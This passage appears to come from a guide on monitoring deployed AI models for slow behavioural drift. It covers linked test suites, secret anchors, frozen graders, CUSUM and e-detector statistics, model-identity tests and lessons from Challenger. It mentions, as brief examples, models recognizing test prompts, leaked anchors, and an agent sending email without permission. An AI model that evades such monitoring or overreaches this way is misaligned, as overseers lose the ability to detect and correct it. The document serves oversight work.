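If the reviewer can still run the old model, comparing both models on suite B is simpler and usually enough. Linking is necessary when an absolute limit was set on suite A. A limit of 5 percent on A corresponds to about 11 percent on B. The developer should publish the calculation, because someone who saw only the two limits might think the developer had more than doubled the violations it allows. Linking is also the only way to compare a new model with one that can no longer be run and was never tested on suite B.

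### When the shift differs between models

Linking assumes that moving from A to B changes both models' log-odds by the same amount. METR's revision provides a rough check, because several models took both suites. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes on the new suite and 138 on the old one. Suppose METR had never run GPT-5 on the old suite and had to estimate that result from another model's change. (Time horizons are lengths of time, so the calculation uses ratios instead of log-odds.)

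| Model used as the link | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Estimate for GPT-5 on the old suite, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 505 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 193 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 166 |

Every estimate is too high, and the one that relies on GPT-4 is nearly four times the measured value. Some of the error is noise, since METR's margins of error are wide. But GPT-4 is also by far the weakest model in the table, and its results depend on much shorter tasks than GPT-5's do. A link is more trustworthy when the linking model resembles the new one in ability and behaviour.

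Errors in an answer key also break the assumption. If 40 percent of a suite's keys are wrong and mark correct answers as incorrect, a strong model that solves 80 percent of the problems scores 48 percent, and a weak one that solves 10 percent scores 6 percent. Correcting the keys shifts the strong model's log-odds by about 1.5 and the weak one's by about 0.6, because the weak model had few correct answers that could be marked wrong. In this case, regrading every model's stored answers is much safer than linking.

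Linking fails when a score is 0 or 100 percent, because the log-odds are not finite. Astra's score of 100 percent on the original ExploitBench therefore can't be used to estimate a shift. A safety test that the old model never fails has the same problem, so the prompts used for linking need to include some that the old model fails reasonably often.

### How errors grow over many links

A link also has sampling error. With 1,700 fresh prompts on each suite, the shift of 0.864 would have a standard error of about 0.15. That error alone means the new model's 4.5 percent on suite A could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.9 percent.

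If the developer keeps revising its suite and links each edition only to the one before, it has to add up the shifts, and their errors accumulate. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard error grows with the square root of the number of links. After nine links it is 0.15 × √9, or 0.45, and the true rate behind an estimate of 4.5 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 10.2 percent. The reviewer then cannot tell whether the violation rate has halved or doubled from its original level.

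Errors in the same direction add up, so a bias of only 0.05 per link reaches 0.45 after nine links, enough to make a true rate of 7.0 percent look like 4.6 percent. This could happen if the developer built every new suite from the previous model's failures. The linking model would do unusually badly on each new suite, so the estimated shift would be too large and the next model's converted rate would be too low. No single link would look wrong, just as no single update looked wrong in the 12-update example.

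The developer can avoid the chain by running the oldest model directly on the newest suite. That leaves one link, with a standard error of about 0.15, however many editions came between. But the oldest model probably resembles the new one least, as GPT-4 did in METR's data. A reviewer can make one link through the oldest model and another through a recent model that was run on both suites. Similar results make the assumption of equal shifts more believable. If the results differ, the reviewer should report both and treat the difference as uncertainty about how far the model has drifted.

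### Secret anchor items

Anchor items are test items that stay the same across editions of a suite. If 400 of 2,000 prompts are anchors, a reviewer can compare any two models on those 400 without estimating how much the change in the test shifted the scores, as long as the grading has not changed. Anchor scores also provide a consistent series for monitoring between releases.

The anchors should cover the same subjects and range of difficulty as the rest of the suite, and the developer's training teams should not be able to see them. A reviewer can check for leaks by writing fresh prompts of the same kind. If the new model does much better on the anchors than on the fresh prompts, and the old model did not, the anchors have probably leaked.

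Epoch AI could make a similar comparison because OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to many but not all of its problems. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the easier problems open to OpenAI and 42 percent of those Epoch had held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25 percent of the open problems and 55 percent of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, which shows that a few dozen problems can establish little.

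A large gap can also have an innocent cause. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Most of the gap came from a few public research tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 generally does well. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about an earlier period, when only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most and their topics were public.

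Keeping the anchors secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The errors in FrontierMath make this a serious drawback, so at least one independent reviewer should see the anchors. An outside tester also exposes the prompts to the developer whenever it runs them on the developer's servers. Anchors also become dated, and a prompt from 2024 may look so unlike current use that a model recognizes it as a test. The developer can replace some anchors in each edition but should keep enough of the oldest ones to compare later models directly with the first.

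### Frozen graders and human checks

People cannot read every answer in a large test suite, so developers often use another model to grade them. Replacing the grader can change the measured violation rate as much as replacing the prompts.

Suppose the original grader catches 90 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable answers. If a model's true violation rate is 4 percent, its measured rate will be about 4.6 percent. The developer then switches to a grader that catches only 70 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of acceptable answers. Meanwhile, an update raises the model's true rate to 5 percent. The measured rate falls to about 4.0 percent, so the model appears to have improved when it actually got worse.

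The developer can keep scores comparable by freezing the grader, which means using the same grading model, instructions and settings for every version. However, an old grader may misgrade longer or more technical answers, and a newer model may have learned to write answers that the grader scores highly. When the developer has to replace the grader, it should run both graders on the same stored answers and publish the difference in scores.

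People should also check a sample of the grades, including answers that the grader passed. If they check only flagged answers, they will find false alarms but no missed violations. Checking 500 answers at five minutes each takes one person about 42 hours, and adding a second reader doubles the total.

The readers' own standards can shift too. After a year of reading flattering answers, people may stop noticing the flattery, much as NASA's engineers got used to eroded O-rings. The developer can test for this by mixing in answers that readers judged a year or two earlier, without showing the old verdicts. If readers now accept answers they once marked as violations, their standards have loosened, and the developer can measure by how much.

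### Keeping old models runnable

Every direct comparison requires access to the old model. METR tested only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed substantial changes to the software around them. Some of the missing models were also too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model usable. The developer also needs the rest of the snapshot, hardware that can still run it, and staff who understand the setup. It has to protect the old weights from theft as carefully as those of a current model with the same abilities. Outside testers depend on the developer for access, so an agreement for an independent review should cover old versions as well as the new one.

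A developer that cannot keep every version can keep the original, the last fully reviewed version and the current one. It can store the other versions' answers so that a new grader can still assess them. It can also test a model one last time before retiring it. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before the developer withdrew the models, although METR had to use the old software.

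## Detecting slow drift with statistical monitoring

A developer with comparable tests can run them every week, whether or not it has released an update. Weekly testing can reveal changes that nobody submitted for review, such as an edited system prompt or a misconfigured server. It also lets the developer combine evidence over many weeks, which helps detect drift too slow to show in any one comparison.

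The results vary by chance, however. Suppose a model violates its specification on 2 percent of prompts and the developer tests it on 1,000 fresh audit prompts a week. The developer should find 20 violations a week on average, but could easily find 16 one week and 25 the next. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, is about 4.4 violations here, and the weekly count will fall within that distance of 20 roughly two weeks in three.

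Monitoring compares each result with a target, in this case 20 violations. A false alarm is a signal that the model has changed when it has not, and the detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the signal. More sensitive rules have shorter delays but more false alarms. Engineers measure both with the average run length, which is the average number of results before a signal. According to SAS, a maker of statistical software, the average run length should be long while results are on target and short once they have shifted.

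### Three rules applied to the same counts

Suppose the model slowly gets worse, so that the expected count rises by one violation each week, to 21 in week 1, 22 in week 2 and so on. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume at first that every count equals its expected value.

The simplest rule is a single-point limit, which signals when one week's count is more than three standard deviations above the target. Here the limit is 33.2, so the rule first signals in week 14, at 34 violations. False alarms are rare. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from another software company, SigmaXL, gives a rate of one false alarm in about 370 results for a chart with limits both above and below the target. With only the upper limit, as in this example, the rate would be about one in 410 weeks. But the rule uses only one week's count at a time, so it would not signal during ten weeks in a row at 30 violations,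 even though such a run would almost never occur by chance.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \text{target} - k)$$

Here *x(t)* is the count in week *t*, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *k*, usually half a standard deviation, keeps ordinary variation from building up. The formula replaces any negative sum with zero, so a run of good weeks cannot hide a later decline. The chart signals when *S(t)* passes a limit, here five standard deviations. In this example, *k* is about 2.2 and the limit is about 22.

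| Week | Violations | Excess over target, minus *k* | *S(t)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 26 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 27 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| 9 | 29 | 6.8 | 26.6 (signal) |

The CUSUM signals in week 9, five weeks before the single-point limit, although no weekly count has been higher than 29.

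The third rule uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Each week, the developer adds 20 percent of the new count to 80 percent of the previous average, starting from the target. This average varies only about a third as much as a single count, so a limit set three of its standard deviations above the target is 24.4. In the example, the average passes this limit in week 8, when it reaches 24.7. Whether the developer uses CUSUM or EWMA therefore matters much less than using one of them.

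The gap between weeks 9 and 14 somewhat overstates the CUSUM's benefit, because real counts vary and a high count by chance can cross the single-point limit early. Allowing for this variation, the single-point limit would signal in about week 10 on average and the CUSUM in about week 8. The CUSUM has a bigger advantage when a change is small and then stays the same size. If the expected count rose from 20 to 25 and stayed there, the CUSUM would take about 9 weeks on average to signal and the single-point limit about 21.

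The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. It would raise about one every 900 weeks if the counts followed a bell curve exactly, and somewhat more with real counts, which range further above the average than below it. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes that a limit of four standard deviations detects small shifts faster than a limit of five but raises more false alarms. In this example, a limit of four would give the signal one week earlier and nearly triple the rate of false alarms.

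A CUSUM would also have helped with the 12 updates of half a point each. If the developer released one every four weeks and ran the chart throughout, the sum would pass the limit in the sixth week, two weeks after the second update, when the violation rate was 3 percent. The step-by-step comparisons had less than a one-in-five chance of flagging either of those updates.

The developer needs to measure the target precisely before starting the chart. If the true average is 20 violations a week but the developer estimates 15 from a small test, the CUSUM will probably signal within a few months even though the model never changed. An estimate from 10,000 prompts would typically be off by no more than about 1.4 violations a week.

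After a risky update, the developer can start the CUSUM partway to its limit. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, this "head start" has little effect when nothing is wrong and gives a faster signal when something is. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides free software that calculates average run lengths for CUSUM and EWMA charts, including when the average drifts gradually. A reviewer can use it to compare settings before choosing them.

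### Baselines that move

Suppose the developer instead compares each week's count with the average of the previous four. In week 9 the count is 29 and the previous four average 26.5, so the difference is 2.5. It stays at 2.5 for as long as violations keep rising by one a week, even after a year, when the model has 72 a week. A limit of three standard deviations on this difference is about 14.8, allowing for the uncertainty in the four-week average, so the rule never signals apart from an occasional chance alarm.

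A detector that keeps updating its baseline misses slow drift because the baseline drifts too, as it does when reviewers compare each version only with the previous one. The moving baseline would signal reliably only if violations rose by about six or more every week. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also averages recent weeks, but it compares that average with a fixed target, so small increases add up to a difference it can detect.

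A software default can also create a moving baseline. SigmaXL's CUSUM template uses the average of the data as its target if the user does not enter one. In the example, the first nine weeks average 25 violations. With that target, the sum in week 9 would be 2.6 instead of 26.6, and the chart would show nothing wrong. Developers can make the same mistake by hand if they recalculate the target after every approved update.

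Moving baselines can detect sudden changes without requiring a chosen target. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used one to monitor 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models to other people's software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next token (a word or part of a word). Their detector compared each set of 24 results with the previous 24. It signalled a change when the difference passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference.

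They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a particular change, though one said it made changes regularly. The study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this is weak evidence against slow drift, because if a model changed a little each day, neighbouring sets of results would look much alike. The researchers suggest trying CUSUM as an alternative.

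A later study by some of the same researchers, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used a fixed reference. It looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, so that even at the lowest randomness setting it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie, after which it gives only one.

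They collected 50 answers per prompt at the start, then compared three new ones with them every day for 23 days. Across 53 endpoints they found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Because the reference stayed fixed, gradual changes could have built up in the comparison, but 23 days is too short to learn much about slow drift.

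### Methods that allow continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the reviewer uses it once. A reviewer who tests a fresh sample every week for a year has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) instead recommends "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold no matter how often the reviewer checks the results or when they stop.

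One such method is the e-process, which is easiest to understand as a series of fair bets. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and bets against the claim that the model's violation rate is still 2 percent. If the claim is true, the bets gain nothing on average, so the score's expected value never exceeds 1, no matter when the reviewer stops, and a high score is unlikely. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the false-alarm probability to at most α by signaling when the score reaches 1/α. For a limit of 5 percent, that score is 20.

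To look for a rise in the violation rate from 2 to 3 percent, the reviewer can multiply the score by 3/2 for every violation and by 97/98 for every acceptable answer. A week with 20 violations in 1,000 prompts multiplies the score by about 0.14, and a week with 30 multiplies it by about 9. If the score starts at 1, two weeks with 30 violations each raise it to about 84, well past the limit.

This delays detection when a model behaves well for a long time first. After ten ordinary weeks, the score has fallen to a few billionths, and a jump to 30 violations would then take 11 weeks to detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed a solution in *E-detectors* (2022). The survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an e-detector uses many e-processes, each meant to detect a change that begins at a different time. The reviewer can start a new one every week and add up their scores.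 A CUSUM has a similar effect because its sum cannot fall below zero.

An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas an e-detector limits how often false alarms occur. If the alarm threshold is 500 and the score is updated weekly, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 500 weeks. Anyone who monitors a model indefinitely with an e-detector should expect a false alarm eventually.

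*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applied a test of this kind to changes in toxic language and translation quality. The test detected changes with hundreds of prompts, and its tolerance setting let an auditor ignore changes too small to matter. To catch slow drift, an auditor should measure each new version against the same fixed version, because if each is compared only with the one before it, changes within the tolerance can add up unnoticed.

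Anytime-valid methods can also give a range for the violation rate, called a confidence sequence, but the range may be wide. After 1,000 prompts, the formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 5.5 percentage points either side of the measured rate, compared with about 0.9 points for an ordinary one-time estimate of a 2 percent rate. This is partly because the formula does not narrow the range when the rate is low. The guarantees can also fail when the population changes, a problem Feng warns about for repeated approval tests.

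### Testing whether a model is the same

The number of violations can stay the same even when the model has changed completely. Model identity tests check for any change in the answers, good or bad. They are useful to a customer or outside reviewer who has approved one version and wants to know whether the provider is still serving it.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service being tested. The test measures how much the answers differ between the two sources relative to how much they differ within each. To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the reviewer can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and repeat the measurement. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ.

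With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting alterations such as a hidden watermark or weights stored less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have.

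They also trained a model further on computer code and then tested whether its continuations of Wikipedia articles had changed. The test usually detected a change, which supports the concern that an update for one purpose can alter unrelated behaviour. Reviewers should therefore also monitor behaviour the developer did not mean to change.

A pass on this test is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found several whose answers did not match the official ones. It cautions that a pass does not prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples it uses. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the original model. When a developer openly updates a model, a failure after each release is unsurprising, so the test is more useful for finding unannounced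 changes between releases.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known early study of drift in deployed models, shows how easily people can misread a large change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first edition of the study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

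All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". The article concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that the default guess had changed. It distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt), and found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

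Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. In June, GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite. (The paper gives 99.7 percent, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7.) GPT-4 also no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

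The March version seems to have done better than guessing, since always answering "prime" would have scored only 50 percent on the balanced test. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so about two-thirds would have been divisible by 2 or 5, whereas the newsletter used only harder composites, with no factor below 30. The March version could probably spot the easy composites but not the hard ones. The critics were still right that the first test had made a change of habit look like a collapse.

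The critics similarly objected that the coding test in the study's first edition did not check whether the code itself was correct. The test counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as the model wrote it, and the June version tended to add text around its code. The later edition also requires the code to pass unit tests, which check that it does what it should. The added text could still break a company's software if that software ran the answers automatically, so a change in behaviour can matter even when the model is just as capable.

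A safety test needs the same balance. If the audit prompts include only harmful requests, a model that starts refusing everything will show a violation rate of zero. The developer should also include harmless requests and count wrongful refusals separately.

### Drift in deployed models since 2024

More recent studies have found changes even when the model's name stayed the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared API tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio had reversed. Other people had run the August tests, but ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same across both sets, which makes a difference in method a less likely explanation. Developers can use the same safeguard by testing an old snapshot alongside the current model, because a fault in the test should affect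 both.

A fixed version number does not always prevent drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model had changed even though the researchers requested the same version each time. The model reasoned before answering on 59 percent of attempts in June and on 100 percent later. One measure of its bias halved while a closely related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

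Some apparent drift comes from the test itself. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to judge the same items twice a day in the weeks before the US midterm elections, changing their order each day but not within a day. Scores differed more between days, even consecutive ones, than within a day. The study attributes this mostly to the new order, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgment of events from months earlier. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the order fixed, or by shuffling it for every run so that its effect becomes part of the ordinary variation between runs.

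*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures ordinary variation with a null test, in which an unchanged model answers the same questions twice. In one set of 180 questions, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan found that an AI grader caused only 2 to 16 percent of the variation in comparisons between models, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest. In that experiment, adding questions would have improved the measurement more than a better grader would have.

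Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that each test would detect 80 percent of the time. Some of the tests could reliably detect a drift of 3 points, but others could reliably detect only drifts of more than 20 points, so a reviewer who reads "no change" in a monitoring report should ask for this figure.

A deployment fault may affect only some users. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice. One of the bugs sent requests to the wrong servers. At its peak, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper.

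A fault like that is hard to see in an average. If the violation rate were 5 percent on the affected requests and 2 percent on the rest, the overall rate would be about 2.5 percent, which the weekly CUSUM would take about nine weeks to detect. A developer could find the fault sooner by recording which server handled each audit prompt and comparing the servers. The audit prompts also have to be routed the same way as users' requests, or they may never reach the faulty machines.

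In spring 2026, three more changes degraded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that they affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface programmers use to reach the model directly. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's own checks missed them because staff were using different builds from customers, one bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality. More frequent testing with the same suite and builds would probably not have found the difference in builds or the idle-session bug.

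### Monitoring many measures

A developer will want to monitor more than the overall violation rate, but each extra chart adds false alarms. If it runs 50 independent CUSUM charts that each average one false alarm every 900 weeks, it should expect a false alarm about every 18 weeks. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Combining all the measures into one score would reduce the false alarms but could hide real drift. If one of ten measures doubles from 2 to 4 percent and the others stay at 2, the average rises only to 2.2 percent. Kaplan saw this happen after training a model on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points, but the overall score across seven measures did not change. In a repeat with new questions, the share fell by 12 points.

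The developer can instead keep the charts separate and raise their limits. Raising the CUSUM limit from five to about nine standard deviations would bring the false alarms across all 50 charts back to roughly one in 900 weeks. In the example of one extra violation a week, ignoring random variation, the signal would come in week 11 instead of week 9. The delay is short because evidence builds up quickly once a drift is under way. The developer can also set lower limits for the most dangerous behaviours and higher ones for the rest.

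This calculation assumes that the measures vary independently, but one change to the model may affect several at once. E-detectors don't need this assumption, because the average of many e-detectors is also an e-detector. The developer can apply one limit to the average and keep the same guarantee on false alarms, however the measures are related, and can still use the separate scores to see which measure caused the signal.

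### What monitoring cannot show

Monitoring can't detect changes in behaviour that no prompt tests. The results of a weekly test of 1,000 short questions could stay on target for years while the model became more likely to delete files during long tasks. Rare behaviour is hard to detect even when the prompts cover it. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 prompts a week would reveal it about once every two years.

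The settings used in monitoring matter as well as the prompts. Kaplan trained a model on data in which three-quarters of the medical answers were harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of acceptable answers on self-interest was only 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained on correct answers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning switched off, it was 30.4 points lower. A developer that monitored the model only with reasoning on would have missed this change, and customers often switch reasoning off to save time or money.

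Every chart can also stay on target while the model treats its users worse if the test prompts have leaked or the model can tell it is being tested. To guard against leaks, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends using fresh prompts alongside the fixed ones.

Fixed prompts cannot reveal a change in what users ask for. Suppose a model violates its specification on 10 percent of requests for personal advice and 1 percent of everything else. If personal advice grows from a tenth of all requests to three-tenths, the overall violation rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 percent even though the model is the same. A weekly sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protections, would show the rise but not whether the users or the model had changed. If a developer runs both kinds of test and violations rise in real conversations but not on the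 fixed prompts, a change in the requests is a likely explanation, though the fixed prompts may also have stopped working as a test.

A chart can't show whether a detected change is bad. Longer answers might be clearer or just padded, and more refusals might reflect better or worse judgment. A rise in violations could come from a grader that has become better at recognizing them. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of answers from before and after the change, preferably without knowing which is which.

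## Recording anomalies and limiting exceptions

Reviewers will see many warnings that do not justify stopping a release, but they still have to record these warnings in a form that lets someone spot a pattern later. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers had several years of O-ring warnings to consider, but they left out the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

### The flights without damage

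The discussion lasted three hours and concerned a forecast of 31 degrees Fahrenheit at launch. *Challenger*, a university teaching note by Cherry, reproduces the data the participants used. They compared seven flights that had damage in the field joints. The coldest flight, at 53 degrees, had the most damaged rings, but a flight at 75 degrees had two damaged rings. They concluded that the flight record gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

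The participants knew the temperatures of the flights with damage, but to work out how often damage occurred at each temperature, they also needed to count the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later did this and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all 4 flights at 63 degrees or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300.

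Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) reanalysed the 23 flights with O-ring data using logistic regression, which estimates how the log-odds of damage change with temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists the number of damaged rings on each flight, out of six. Fitting that kind of model to his list gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 5.085 - 0.1156\,T$$

where *p* is the chance of damage to any one ring and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The chance is about 3 percent at 75 degrees, 26 percent at 53 and 82 percent at 31. The last figure is very uncertain, because no Shuttle had launched within 22 degrees of that temperature. The true chance could plausibly have been anywhere from 16 to 99 percent.

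Damage to one O-ring does not necessarily destroy a Shuttle. Dalal and colleagues estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13 percent at 31 degrees and at least 2 percent at 60 degrees. On those figures, waiting for a 60-degree day would have removed most of the risk.

This analysis is much easier to do after the accident. The engineers suspected the cold, but they had only one evening to make their case. NASA had also changed the putty, reused more booster casings and stopped inspecting the O-rings at the launch site, so temperature was not the only possible cause of the damage. The engineers also had little encouragement to use statistics. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". Those who opposed the launch argued mainly from physical evidence.

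That is a fair defence of the people on the call, but a weaker defence of the process. The coldest flight had taken place a year earlier, and anyone with a list of every flight and its temperature could have compared 4 out of 4 with 3 out of 20 in a few minutes.

A reviewer of AI updates can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent does 40 long tasks and 2,000 short ones in testing, and sends email without permission in four of the long tasks and three of the short ones. It misbehaved on 10 percent of the long tasks and 0.15 percent of the short ones, but a reviewer who looks only at the seven failures could conclude that task length matters little. The reviewer can calculate these rates only if the developer also recorded the runs in which nothing happened.

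### What a run of successes can show

Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown 24 Shuttle missions without losing a vehicle. Suppose every flight had the same chance of disaster, *p*. The highest value of *p* that would still give a 5 percent chance of 24 safe flights comes from

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.12$$

The run of successes was compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12 percent per flight, the 95 percent upper bound. A much safer vehicle would be expected to produce the same run, so NASA could not tell from the successes which of the two it had.

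In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support that figure at the 95 percent level. Feynman preferred to start from the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights.

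The calculation also assumes that all the flights were alike, but Challenger's launch was far colder than any before it. AI versions can differ from each other even more than the flights did. If a developer has released 12 updates without a serious incident, the same formula gives an upper bound of 22 percent on the chance of one with the next update, and this bound holds only if that update resembles the earlier ones.

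Developers have the advantage of far more data than NASA, because one version may handle millions of conversations. A million conversations without a serious failure would put the upper bound on the rate of such failures at about three in a million. But the bound applies only to that version and those uses, and only if somebody would have noticed every failure. At 10 million conversations a week, a rate of three in a million would still mean 30 serious failures a week.

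Near-failures can reveal a problem long before a disaster does, but people often find them reassuring. Officials cleared Challenger's flight partly because O-ring erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack at all. Similarly, if a developer expected a model to get past none of three safeguards, a reviewer should not be reassured that it got past only one.

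Experiments described in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* suggest that this reaction is common. People who learned of a near-miss chose a riskier option because the risk seemed lower to them, although they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking reviewers for a probability may therefore not reveal that they have become more tolerant of risk, so it is safer to look at what they approve.

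### Trimming the margin

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, describe a process they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success changes their beliefs about the chance of future success, so they make adjustments that lower that chance. NASA (2013) describes something similar in its own history. Extra checks made its rockets more dependable but more expensive, and engineers and managers later cut back on safety measures to save money.

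Feynman found a detailed example in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have begun with a civil aviation rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time being certified. In civil aviation, a cracked turbine blade counts as a failure. The earliest known crack in a Shuttle blade appeared after 1,375 seconds of running at full power or its equivalent, and NASA then set 1,375 seconds as the limit for those blades.

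The factor of two was no longer applied, and the new limit was a time at which a blade had already cracked. The previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have begun well before 1,375 seconds. Some people then defended the criteria by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but asked how well anybody knew that they did.

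Starbuck and Milliken write that organizations keep fine-tuning their operations, gradually reducing safety margins, until a serious failure occurs. That is probably too strong, because Feynman found no such decline in the checking of the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. When managers suggested cutting the tests, Feynman argued that NASA should save money by making fewer changes and keep testing each one as thoroughly. A developer that releases many AI updates can also choose between testing each update less and releasing fewer of them.

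### One log for every version

The procedures that follow are proposals based mainly on what went wrong with the Shuttle, and their value for AI updates is untested.

In 1983 NASA narrowed its reporting rules, so that project offices no longer had to tell the program's managers about safety problems or trends. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center submitted the change to streamline the system. During 1984 and 1985, none of the monthly problem reports from the Marshall Space Flight Center went to those managers, though one copy went to a flight control engineer at Johnson.

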